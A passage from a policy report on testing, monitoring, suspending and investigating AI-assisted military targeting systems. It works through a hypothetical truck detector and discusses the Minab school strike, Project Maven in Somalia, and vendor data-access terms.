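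The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office's authorised civilian posts in GAO's table total 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO for a higher starting figure, 126. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

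Not all of that fall was due to the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programmes were removed because they were cancelled or merged, or because oversight was judged no longer necessary. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office's acting director is more positive, writing in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to ensure adequate testing and independent evaluations.

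It is too early to say whether the cuts have allowed a faulty AI system to pass testing. The evidence so far concerns staff and workload, and nobody has published a comparison of test quality before and after the cuts.

GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for test results. The office relies on one run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. Several years after a strike, an investigator who wants the detector's results from tests in snow will depend on whoever has kept them.

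## Monitoring the model and deciding when to test again

A test report describes one model, one camera and one set of surroundings at the time of the test. When any of these changes, the report may no longer apply, but the software will keep producing scores as before. Even if the truck detector had passed a thorough test in the snow in January, the unit would have learned little about how well it would work in the mud in April.

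Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, advise the Pentagon to stop thinking of testing as a single event. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also says that operational testing must keep pace with a model's development and continue after fielding. But Lugo and Davis found little or no direction in the main acquisition guidance on when to retrain a model or how to handle declining performance, so programmes may have to write their own rules.

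### How much retesting each change needs

Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but it would take so long that people would find ways around it. The amount of retesting should depend on which of the old results the change could affect. For the truck detector, reasonable rules might be:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code, same weights | Scores near the threshold | Run both versions on the same stored images and compare each vehicle |
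| Retrained model | Any error rate, and calibration | All stored tests, with results by vehicle type, then a short local trial |
| New camera | Scores and calibration | Film the same known vehicles with both cameras; repeat all tests if the scores differ |
| New camouflage or decoys | Share of trucks found | Test those trucks and decoys; the civilian results still stand |
| Move to a similar area | Precision, and results for unfamiliar local vehicles | Estimate the new share of military vehicles; film local vehicles for a day |
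| New terrain or season | Every error rate | Full validation for the new conditions |

Developers can compare two similar versions quickly because both give the same result for most vehicles. Suppose the only change from version 3.2 to 3.3 is faster code. The developers run 3.3 on the 1,500 vehicles from the desert test, and 1,497 get the same result as with 3.2. The other three all scored within 0.01 of the threshold, so the developers can release 3.3 with some confidence. If 60 results had changed, they would have to find out why.

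Comparing the two versions can't fill gaps in the earlier tests. Nobody had validated version 3.2 in snow, so even if version 3.3 matched it perfectly, 3.3 would still be unvalidated in snow. It would also make the same mistakes with buses as 3.2.

Retesting is quicker if the test images already exist. The Department of Defense manual calls for a test set that is withheld from developers and grows over time. A unit could add checked images from each deployment and so test every new version on a harder set without much extra work.

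A rule can require a retest for each software update or move, because these have known dates. An enemy gives no notice before changing camouflage, so the unit has to detect that change by monitoring.

### The 108 flags

In a test, someone knows what every vehicle is, but in the field most vehicles drive out of view and nobody ever finds out what they were. The easiest things to monitor are therefore the images and the model's scores.

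Software can compare the brightness, contrast and camera angle of incoming video with those of the test images. In the snowy town, brightness alone would probably have raised an alarm on the first day. An alarm doesn't mean the detector is making more mistakes, since some changes are harmless. The software can also miss a change that matters. If the enemy starts moving soldiers in ordinary buses, the video will look the same as last month's, but a bus will no longer be a reliable sign of civilians.

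The share of vehicles flagged is an even weaker guide. Suppose the detector flags 108 of 1,000 vehicles on the supply road. The unit expected exactly that number, but a very different situation would also produce it:

| | Expected | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 100 | 10 |
| Trucks flagged, at 90% recall | 90 | 9 |
| Civilian vehicles | 900 | 990 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 10% |
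| Civilian vehicles flagged | 18 | 99 |
| All flags | 108 | 108 |
| Precision | 83% | 8% |

The share flagged depends on three unknowns:

share flagged = (recall × share military) + (false-positive rate × (1 − share military))

Counting more vehicles would make the left side more precise but would not separate the unknowns on the right. The coincidence is also more plausible than it looks, because the same snowfall could keep army trucks off the road and make the detector perform worse.

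The scores may hint at which case holds. If vehicles score as they did in the desert, about 89 of the 108 flags in the expected case will be above 0.90. In the other case fewer than 60 will be, provided that wrong flags still divide evenly between scores above and below 0.90. But a detector that has learned to treat buses as trucks may give buses very high scores, and then the scores won't help distinguish the two cases.

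Checking a random sample of ten flags is enough to tell the two cases apart. About eight should be correct in the expected case and about one in the other. Concluding that the expected case holds if five or more are correct, and the other case if fewer are, would give the right answer over 99% of the time.

### Samples, corrections and damage reports

Software should choose the sample, because analysts tend to pick doubtful or easy cases. The checkers need better evidence than the original frame, such as a second sensor or a closer pass, and they shouldn't see the detector's score. Some vehicles will remain unclear. If 38 of 50 flags were right, 5 were wrong and 7 stayed unclear, the unit should report a precision of 76% to 90% for the sample instead of dropping the seven.

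Checking flagged vehicles doesn't show how many trucks the detector missed. In the expected case, ten military trucks are among the 892 vehicles without a flag. Based on the desert scores, about six of them would be among the 42 vehicles scoring between 0.60 and 0.80, and the other four among the 850 with lower scores. The unit could check half of the 42 and one in 50 of the rest. Each missed truck found in the group of 42 would then count as two, and each one found in the larger group would count as 50. The estimate for the larger group would be very rough, but if the unit checked only the 42, it would not find trucks that the detector doesn't recognise at all.

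Analysts' corrections take no extra work to collect, but they are hard to interpret. If analysts reject 5 of 108 flags, the detector may have made 5 mistakes, or it may have made 50 and they noticed only 5. The number of rejections may fall because the model has improved or because analysts have stopped checking. The log should include how long each review took and whether the analyst opened the video. The unit should also compare the corrections with its random sample.

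Damage assessments cover only what someone attacked. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), drawing on research by Hathaway and Khan, describes American post-strike data collection as under-resourced, often incomplete, and slow where access is difficult. Most assessments determine whether the attack achieved its objective or the target needs another strike, and they rarely cover the effect on civilians. These gaps mostly hide wrong flags. A report that a destroyed "truck" was a bus is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, while a month without such reports is weak evidence that the detector is accurate.

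Units also have to combine their results, because a commander who sees only one unit's reports could miss a problem. If the false-positive rate in testing was 2%, a unit that checks 50 civilian vehicles should find about one wrongly flagged. It would find three or more about 8% of the time by chance, so its commander might reasonably dismiss that result. But if ten units each find three, the total is 30 in 500 instead of the expected 10, and the probability of a total that high by chance is less than one in a million.

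### Repeated legal assessment

Many states review a weapon's legality only once, just before they adopt it. But according to Kwik, Britain reviews a weapon again when its use or capability changes, and Belgium does so when relevant new information emerges. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires new approval for an autonomous weapon if, among other things, the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially.

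Kwik objects that most such rules apply only when the system or its surroundings change, whereas sometimes only what people know changes. Kwik gives two hypothetical cases. In one, autonomous drones kill civilians because the pattern on local traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuses the software. In the other, officers under pressure write urgent prompts to a language model, which then favours speed over accuracy and misidentifies targets. Both systems had passed careful tests and both faults were there from the start, yet the systems stayed in use for a month.

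Version 3.2's mistakes with buses are a fault of this kind. The detector made them from the day of its release, so discovering them would not trigger a rule about modifications.

Under Kwik's proposal, every legal approval would be provisional. The state would keep reviewing the system after adopting it, collect data from deployments without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval as soon as the data justified a change. A new review might restrict a system's use instead of banning it. For example, lawyers could allow the drones only where people don't wear the clothing in question, or the truck detector only on roads without buses.

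Commanders would have to respond before a formal review could finish. Kwik accepts several responses to the drone deaths, including grounding the drones, using them only after checking that no local civilians are in the area, and using them only in defence. Checking only for patterned clothing would be wrong, because the pattern's role is still a guess. Until there is better evidence, commanders should act on the broadest plausible explanation, which is that the drones misidentify local civilians. By the same reasoning, a unit that has heard only that the detector flags civilian vehicles shouldn't limit its precautions to buses.

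Kwik presents this as good practice and doesn't claim that the law already requires it. Article 36 speaks of the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it is hard to derive a continuing duty from it. Constant monitoring would also burden poorer states, and some lawyers may dislike fielding a weapon whose approval is openly provisional. Still, every copy of version 3.2 has the same weakness, which gives more reason for a new review than a freak rocket malfunction, which may affect only one rocket and doesn't normally lead armies to review the weapon again.

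Armies also have an incentive not to look for problems. Kwik notes that a commander's inaction can't count as unreasonable if nobody has revealed the risk, so not looking may protect officers from blame. A monitoring plan with dates would make this harder, since skipped checks would be visible.

### How quickly to field new models

The Department of War's January strategy memo (2026) made fielding commercial models within 30 days of their release a primary criterion for buying them. The memo also requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, which could mean running tests faster or running fewer of them.

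The June White House memorandum calls for frontier models "without delay" and for "rigorous" testing, but doesn't specify which takes priority if they conflict. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

There is a serious case for updating models quickly, because a slow update leaves troops with the old model's faults for longer. The January memo argues for pushing updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters including Vincent that the leading supplier may change every month or even every week, so a force tied to one model could fall behind. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than either. However, a model's popularity and speed don't show how often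 it misidentifies targets.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. The 2024 test manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures mature. The 30-day deadline therefore applies to models that the manual doesn't cover.

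Security checks alone can take months. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to launch in early July on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that handles unclassified work (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It launched on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Some tests delay the use of a new model much more than others. Suppose a unit can film 20 new civilian vehicles a day. It would need 15 days to collect the 299 error-free results needed to support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1% in one condition. Testing three conditions would take 45 days, and a newer model might arrive before the unit finished. Running the new model on stored images could take only hours.

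A unit can also run the new version beside the old one on live video, while analysts see only the old one's flags. If the two disagree on 40 of 1,000 vehicles, checkers can start with those 40. They still need to check a sample of the rest, because both versions may make the same mistake.

Trials with analysts are harder to shorten. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wants more efficient testing but cautions that technical measures may not match performance in operations. A 30-day deadline is easier to defend for a model that summarises reports than for one that nominates targets, whose mistakes can kill someone before the next update.

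### Rollback and suspension

Rollback means replacing a model and its settings with an earlier version of both. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and rollback is one such action. Rollback works only if someone has kept the old version and its settings. The log should show that every device has switched back.

The earlier version may have been replaced for good reason. In snow, going back from version 3.2 to 3.1 would mean far fewer buses wrongly flagged but many more trucks missed. The supplier of a hosted language model may also no longer offer the old version.

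Suspension means that nobody may use the model's output for targeting until someone has dealt with the problem. The unit should write down the conditions in advance, because under pressure there will always be a reason to carry on. For the truck detector, they could be:

- The hash of the loaded weights doesn't match the manifest.
- A required guardrail has stopped working.
- The unit has left the validated conditions, and nobody has approved an exception.
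- A strike on a flagged vehicle has harmed civilians, and nobody can yet rule out the detector as a cause.
- Fewer than 34 of the 50 flags in the weekly random check were right.

The last limit suits the supply road, where about 42 of 50 should be right. If nothing has changed, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in 450 weeks. If precision has fallen to 60%, the check will trigger a suspension in about 84% of weeks, but if it has fallen only to 75%, that drops to about 10%. Detecting smaller declines requires more checks or results pooled over several weeks.

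Suspending the detector can be dangerous, since analysts working without it may miss trucks that threaten their own side. A partial suspension may be enough, with analysts using its flags only to decide where to look. Any analyst on duty should be able to suspend the detector. Restarting it should require a commander's approval and a test result that addresses the problem that led to the suspension.

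Neither step removes the flags that the model has already produced. If the unit withdraws version 3.2 at noon, a bus that the model flagged at nine may still be on a target list. Someone has to search the log for every output from that version, find the targets that depend on those outputs, and put those targets on hold until a person has checked them again.

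## Judging a strike from the record

Suppose the vehicle in log entry 48,211 was a bus, and the strike killed its passengers. Suspending the truck detector prevents more such flags, but an inquiry still has to establish what went wrong and whether anyone is to blame. It can do this in six steps: preserve the records, identify the model, replay the case, compare the conditions with those the model was validated for, check the thresholds and guardrails, and find out who knew what.

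### From preservation to replay

Investigators should preserve the records before anyone decides whether the case deserves a full inquiry. Copying files takes little effort, and if a ground station overwrites its video every 30 days, the video will be gone before a six-week decision is made. They need the log, the weights, the rule set with its no-strike list, the display settings and the video. They also need emails and chat messages, because people often send warnings about a model that way. They should also copy flags that nobody acted on, which help to show how often the detector was wrong. Somebody outside the unit should hold the copies and their hashes.

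Investigators can identify the model quickly here because the hash in the log entry matches both the manifest and the developer's archive. They should also search the target file for other software, such as a tool that ranked the vehicle after the detector flagged it. On a platform like Maven, that search could take longer than everything else.

A replay gives 0.8127, as logged, so the records are consistent. Investigators can learn more by changing one thing at a time:

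| Change | Result | Would the analyst have seen a flag? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8127 | Yes |
| Version 3.1 instead of 3.2 | 0.37 | No |
| Threshold of 0.85 | 0.8127 | No |
| Three frames above 0.80 required | Only one of 12 frames is above 0.80 | No |
| Up-to-date no-strike list | Clinic 60 metres away | No |

A missing change counts against someone only if they had a reason to make it before the strike, so the four missing changes do not by themselves show that the unit made four mistakes. The score was so close to the threshold that many small changes would have kept the bus off the screen, and one could draw up a similar list after most accidents. The unit had an obvious reason to update a no-strike list that was two years old, but it is less clear that it had a reason to require three frames.

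The stored frame shows snow, but the test report covers only desert and daylight. The inquiry ran its winter test after the strike, so those results can't be held against anyone. The threshold and guardrail records show that the unit had expected one vehicle in 10 to be military and had waived the requirement for a second analyst. The actual share of military vehicles in the town was about one in 100.

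### Who knew what on the day

Finding out who knew about each limitation is usually the slowest step. On 9 January, five days before the strike and with snow on the ground, the battalion commander approved the threshold record, which listed the test basis as "desert, daylight", so the commander had that information. The analyst did not have it because the screen showed no test conditions. The developers had the results for each bus but had never sorted them by vehicle type. Intelligence staff may have known about the clinic without knowing that the software used an old list.

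Dated documents are better evidence than memory, especially after a fatal strike, when people may have reasons to understate what they knew. But a log showing that an officer opened a file doesn't prove that they understood it. If the developer mentions only on page 71 of a 90-page report that the model wasn't tested in snow, it has hardly warned the officer.

Courts have long judged commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on one charge, the devastation of Finnmark in northern Norway, which he had ordered because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges said he might have been wrong, but they accepted that he had honestly believed the danger was urgent. A commander who trusted the detector could make a similar argument, but it would be much weaker if they had signed a document containing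 the warning.

### Five possible findings

| Finding | Developer | Commander | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used within limits, behaved as tested | Little to answer for if the tests were sound | Has to show that accepting the known error rate was reasonable | Should reconsider what error rate it accepts |
| Used within limits, failed in a new way | Has to find the cause and warn every user | Usually not at fault, but has to act once the failure is known | Should restrict other copies and review its approval |
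| Used outside limits, knowingly | Not at fault if the warning was clear | Has to justify the need and the extra checks | Should ask whether its own pressure for targets made this routine |
| Used outside limits, unknowingly | At fault if it withheld or buried the warning | At fault if a reasonable officer would have asked | Has to repair the handover |
| Limits never tested | Should have said so plainly | Should have treated the output as a hint at most | Has to explain why it fielded the system |

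Each of these findings applies to one limit, so a single strike can produce several. The truck detector's unit used it in snow, outside the documented conditions. The commander either knew this or had signed without reading, and an inquiry might treat the two almost alike. On buses, the detector behaved much as it had in the desert test, where it wrongly flagged 25% of them, though nobody had noticed. Nobody had tested whether analysts working at normal pace would catch its mistakes, so the unit had no limit to stay within on that point.

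A finding that the model behaved as tested doesn't clear everyone, because a commander who accepts a 2% error rate still needs some way of catching the wrong flags. Before concluding that the model failed in a new way, investigators should search the developer's files and other units' reports for earlier cases, because that finding is the most comfortable for everyone involved.

A supplier's liability can also depend on the record of its warnings. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't. Victims abroad would face other obstacles in an American court, but a supplier still has good reason to keep proof of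 what it told the customer.

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, so it can owe compensation even if no individual has committed a crime. If everyone took all feasible precautions, there may have been no violation, only a terrible mistake. A state that never tested the system will struggle to make that defence. Just Security has published the argument, about protected emblems, that without a clear standard for measuring compliance the United States falls short of its duty to take precautions.

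### What one outcome proves

One wrong flag, even a fatal one, is almost no evidence that the detector had got worse. If a detector with a 2% false-positive rate processes 500 civilian vehicles in a day, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. The inquiry was also opened only because a flag was wrong, so investigators were certain to find one however good the detector was.

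Suppose investigators then check 500 civilian vehicles from the log and find 30 wrong flags instead of the expected 10, as in the pooled reports from ten units. The expected number has a standard deviation of:

√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1

Thirty is more than six standard deviations above 10, so the 2% rate clearly didn't hold there. The best estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 8%.

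That calculation assumes 500 separate vehicles. If the investigators instead have 50 vehicles filmed ten times each, and the correlation between results for the same vehicle is 0.5, the sample is equivalent to about 91 independent tests. An excess of the same proportion would then arise by chance perhaps 1% to 4% of the time, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The sample also has to be random. If the 500 vehicles come from streets where people had complained, the error rate will look higher than it was.

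Even if the 6% is real, the detector may have behaved as it did in its tests. Buses made up only 4% of the civilian vehicles in the desert test. If 100 of these 500 vehicles are buses, the desert results by vehicle type predict 25 wrong flags on buses and about 4 on the other 400 vehicles, or 29 in all, so 30 is almost exactly what the developers should have expected. Attention would then move from the detector to the people who reported only the average. Investigators therefore need to compare error rates for the same mix of vehicles before they conclude that a model has failed.

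### How the US military investigates strikes

The American military has a short and a long form of inquiry into strikes. The short one, a civilian harm assessment, determines whether a strike probably hurt civilians. In the long one, called an AR 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it, an appointed officer interviews witnesses, collects documents and makes findings. Airwars describes a declassified assessment of a strike that reportedly killed four children in the war against Islamic State. The assessment was brief, as was usual in that war, and didn't recommend an AR 15-6.

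Many of the cases that the US-led coalition admitted in that war began with referrals from Airwars rather than with the military's own reviews. An outside group can often report who died and where, but it can't know that a detector flagged the vehicle. An inquiry that starts from such a referral will probably miss the software's role unless its form includes a question about it. In the al-Rawi case, CENTCOM couldn't say whether its algorithms had supported the strike.

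Fuller investigations can have the same gap. A Pentagon investigation of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia, published by The Intercept (2023), acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child but found that standard procedures had been followed. That finding does not show whether the procedures were good enough. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a second review of the 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria, in which a Maven detector flagged the vehicle, but never released the results.

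The main public outlet is a yearly report that Congress requires. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes the latest edition, in which the Pentagon accepted responsibility for those deaths in Yemen in 2025. Even the shortest assessment would be more useful with four more lines stating whether software proposed the target, which version was used, the log entry number, and whether the conditions matched those in the tests.

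### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Airwars (2026) incident record lists at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Other counts are higher, including the 175 dead that Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* in March.

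US officials say the bombing of Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said a missile struck the school an hour later. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that at about 10, staff had begun calling parents to collect their children. A fresh look at the site might have shown parents arriving, though by then it may have been too late to stop the missiles.

The strike doesn't look like a stray shot. Human Rights Watch (2026) analysed satellite images and found at least eight impact sites, including the school, in and around the naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

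**The outdated entry.** The school stood on land that had once belonged to the compound, and American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. This account comes from *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which retells a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The site had visibly changed. Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website with dozens of photographs of pupils, and a local business listing.

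The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times account in which one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

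The New York Times reported that the imagery the military used was seven years old. But a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the inquiry's findings. If both details are right, imagery from about 2019 should also have shown signs of a school, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Somebody may have looked at the imagery carelessly, or nobody may have looked at it.

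Other checks might have caught the mistake. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted this target. Bloomberg reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists hadn't assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

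### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

The early explanations barely involved AI. Turse's March article described a "targeting error", and the Los Angeles Times account blamed the missed note and the unconnected systems. Some of the targeting experts it quoted hoped that more AI would prevent such mistakes, for example by automatically checking targets against Google Maps.

In September, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which relays this, adds that Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. According to the Chinese report, some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, which is the most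 useful detail for judging the software. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. In late November, former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. They were describing the whole war, so their view is only indirect evidence about Minab.

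Most of this can be true at once. Maven could have worked exactly as programmed and still recommended a wrongly labelled site, staff could have trusted the recommendation, and a person could have approved the strike. The remaining disagreement is over whose job it was to notice that the information was old.

The meaning of "recommended" is also unclear. A trained model may have ranked the site highly, or a simple search may have listed every building labelled IRGC. The Decoder notes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public account names the model, if any, that handled the school.

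The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but it has not published them. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. An independent investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (relayed by DeCamp, 2026, in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since the elections on 3 November.

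### What each trail could settle about Minab

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the military still list the school as an IRGC facility? | Data trail: the entry, its sources and their dates |
| Why did the analyst's note not reach the planners? | Data trail: which databases exchanged information |
| Did a trained model, a fixed rule or a person put the site on the list? | Model trail: the log of outputs |
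| Which version ran, and with what settings? | Model trail: the manifest |
| Did Palantir design Maven to catch outdated entries, and had anyone tested that? | Model trail: intended use and test report |
| Had anyone told CENTCOM staff that it might not catch them? | Model trail: warnings passed to users |
| Did anyone vet the target, and how long did the approver spend on it? | Decision trail |

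A perfect model trail could settle the argument between the CENTCOM staff who expected a warning and the company that says it wasn't responsible for warnings, but it would not have shown that the building was a school.

A replay could help separate bad data from bad software. Investigators would restore the database as it stood on 28 February, run Maven's target selection and see whether the school appears on the list. They would then correct the entry to "school" and run it again. If the school disappears from the list, the wrong entry was enough to explain the recommendation. If it stays, the software has a fault of its own. If the selection used a language model, investigators would need the version of the model in use that day and would have to repeat both runs many times.

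The finding about Maven depends on documents that nobody outside the inquiry has seen. If Palantir told CENTCOM in writing that Maven didn't check the age of database entries, and the warning reached the staff who relied on Maven for that check, they knowingly used it outside its limits. If the warning stopped at a contracts office, they did so without knowing it. If nobody ever tested how Maven handles outdated entries, the state would face the hardest questions, because it used Maven to help choose targets on the first day of a war.

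### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Minab is one strike. A study that Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026 looks for a pattern across many. Shabibi, who wrote the study, compared the alleged US strikes that Airwars had recorded in Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, except for the deaths per 100 strikes, which follow from them:

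| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 strikes to 1 in 5 is also weak evidence by itself, because with so few strikes, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

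Maven may still have contributed to the rise in strikes, because it was meant to speed up targeting. But the study has no comparison group, and other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike.

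The early Maven models had poor accuracy in new terrain, which is some reason to worry about the software itself. They may have done better in Somalia, since the developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. An army may be more willing to try an immature model in such a place, and outsiders are less likely to notice its mistakes.

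Counts of civilian casualties are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and child killed in 2018. Yet the command's own documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars' minimum count is probably closer to the truth, though it includes strikes the United States has never confirmed.

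Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that AI increased the harm, and according to the study, other factors also contributed. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians, but in the remarks quoted, it didn't address the Somali figures. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

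A better study would compare strikes that Maven supported with strikes it didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5, researchers would need roughly 680 strikes in each group. Somalia had 217 in all. The 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks of the Iran war could be enough, if someone recorded which ones an algorithm proposed.

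## Who holds the record and who may see it

A record of which targets an algorithm proposed is useful only to people who can get hold of it. Several organisations usually hold parts of a model trail, each under its own rules. For the truck detector, the parts might lie as follows:

| Holder | What it holds | What could stop an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, labels, results for each test vehicle | Trade secrets; no right of access in the contract |
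| Integrator (the company that built the ground station) | Image preparation, display settings, links to other software | A subcontractor may owe the army nothing directly |
| Unit | Thresholds, waivers, log, video | Classification, routine deletion, and the unit's own interest in the result |
| Test agency | Test reports | Separate secrecy rules, or a contractor that runs the archive |

After the strike on the bus, all four could truthfully report that their part was in order. The developer had delivered the promised version, the ground station had displayed the score correctly, the battalion commander had approved the threshold, and the test report gave a false-positive rate of 2%. Investigators can find the fault only by comparing the labels with the results for buses. An army lawyer cleared to watch the strike video may have no right to see the developer's labels, and the engineers who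 could explain the labels are not cleared to watch the video.

Someone needs authority over all four parts of the record before anything goes wrong. The manifest could state who holds each file, how long they must keep it, and which official can order its release. If no single person can have permission to see all four parts, an investigator can take the same log entry to each holder and supervise as they answer questions about it.

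Inquiries most easily overlook the integrator, who connects the design to the user. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) observes that when a system fails, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error", which leaves out the integrator. The paper is about AI in decisions to go to war, but targeting software also has designers, integrators and users. For example, the truck detector's screen showed a score without any test conditions, which was a fault in the integration rather than in the model or the analyst's work.

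### What the Brennan Center found

In their report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems. Their most direct evidence is a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley. The unit had asked vendors to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they evaluated performance, but they tended to leave out sensitive information, or even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

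In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The memo traced them to the system's "black box" nature, which kept the Army from controlling what users could do or see. The Army said the deficiencies were mitigated immediately.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls opaque AI inside secret national security work a "double black box". Toh and Ayoub argue that private ownership adds a third black box.

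This evidence doesn't show how often companies have refused to give the Pentagon records it requested, and the worksheet review is four years old. But the Pentagon's newer ways of buying software may weaken its position. Hegseth has ordered it to use one of two fast contracting methods by default. One, called "other transactions", gives companies more room to keep intellectual property rights in technology that the government paid them to develop. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

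### What contracts have to secure

Toh and Ayoub advise the Pentagon to use its existing powers to negotiate data rights that allow real auditing. For the truck detector, the terms might be:

| Term | What the army could ask for | Why a weaker term fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | Images and results for every test vehicle | The summary hid the bus errors |
| Notice of changes | Ten days' notice of any change to weights, image preparation or filters | "Material changes only" lets the vendor decide what counts |
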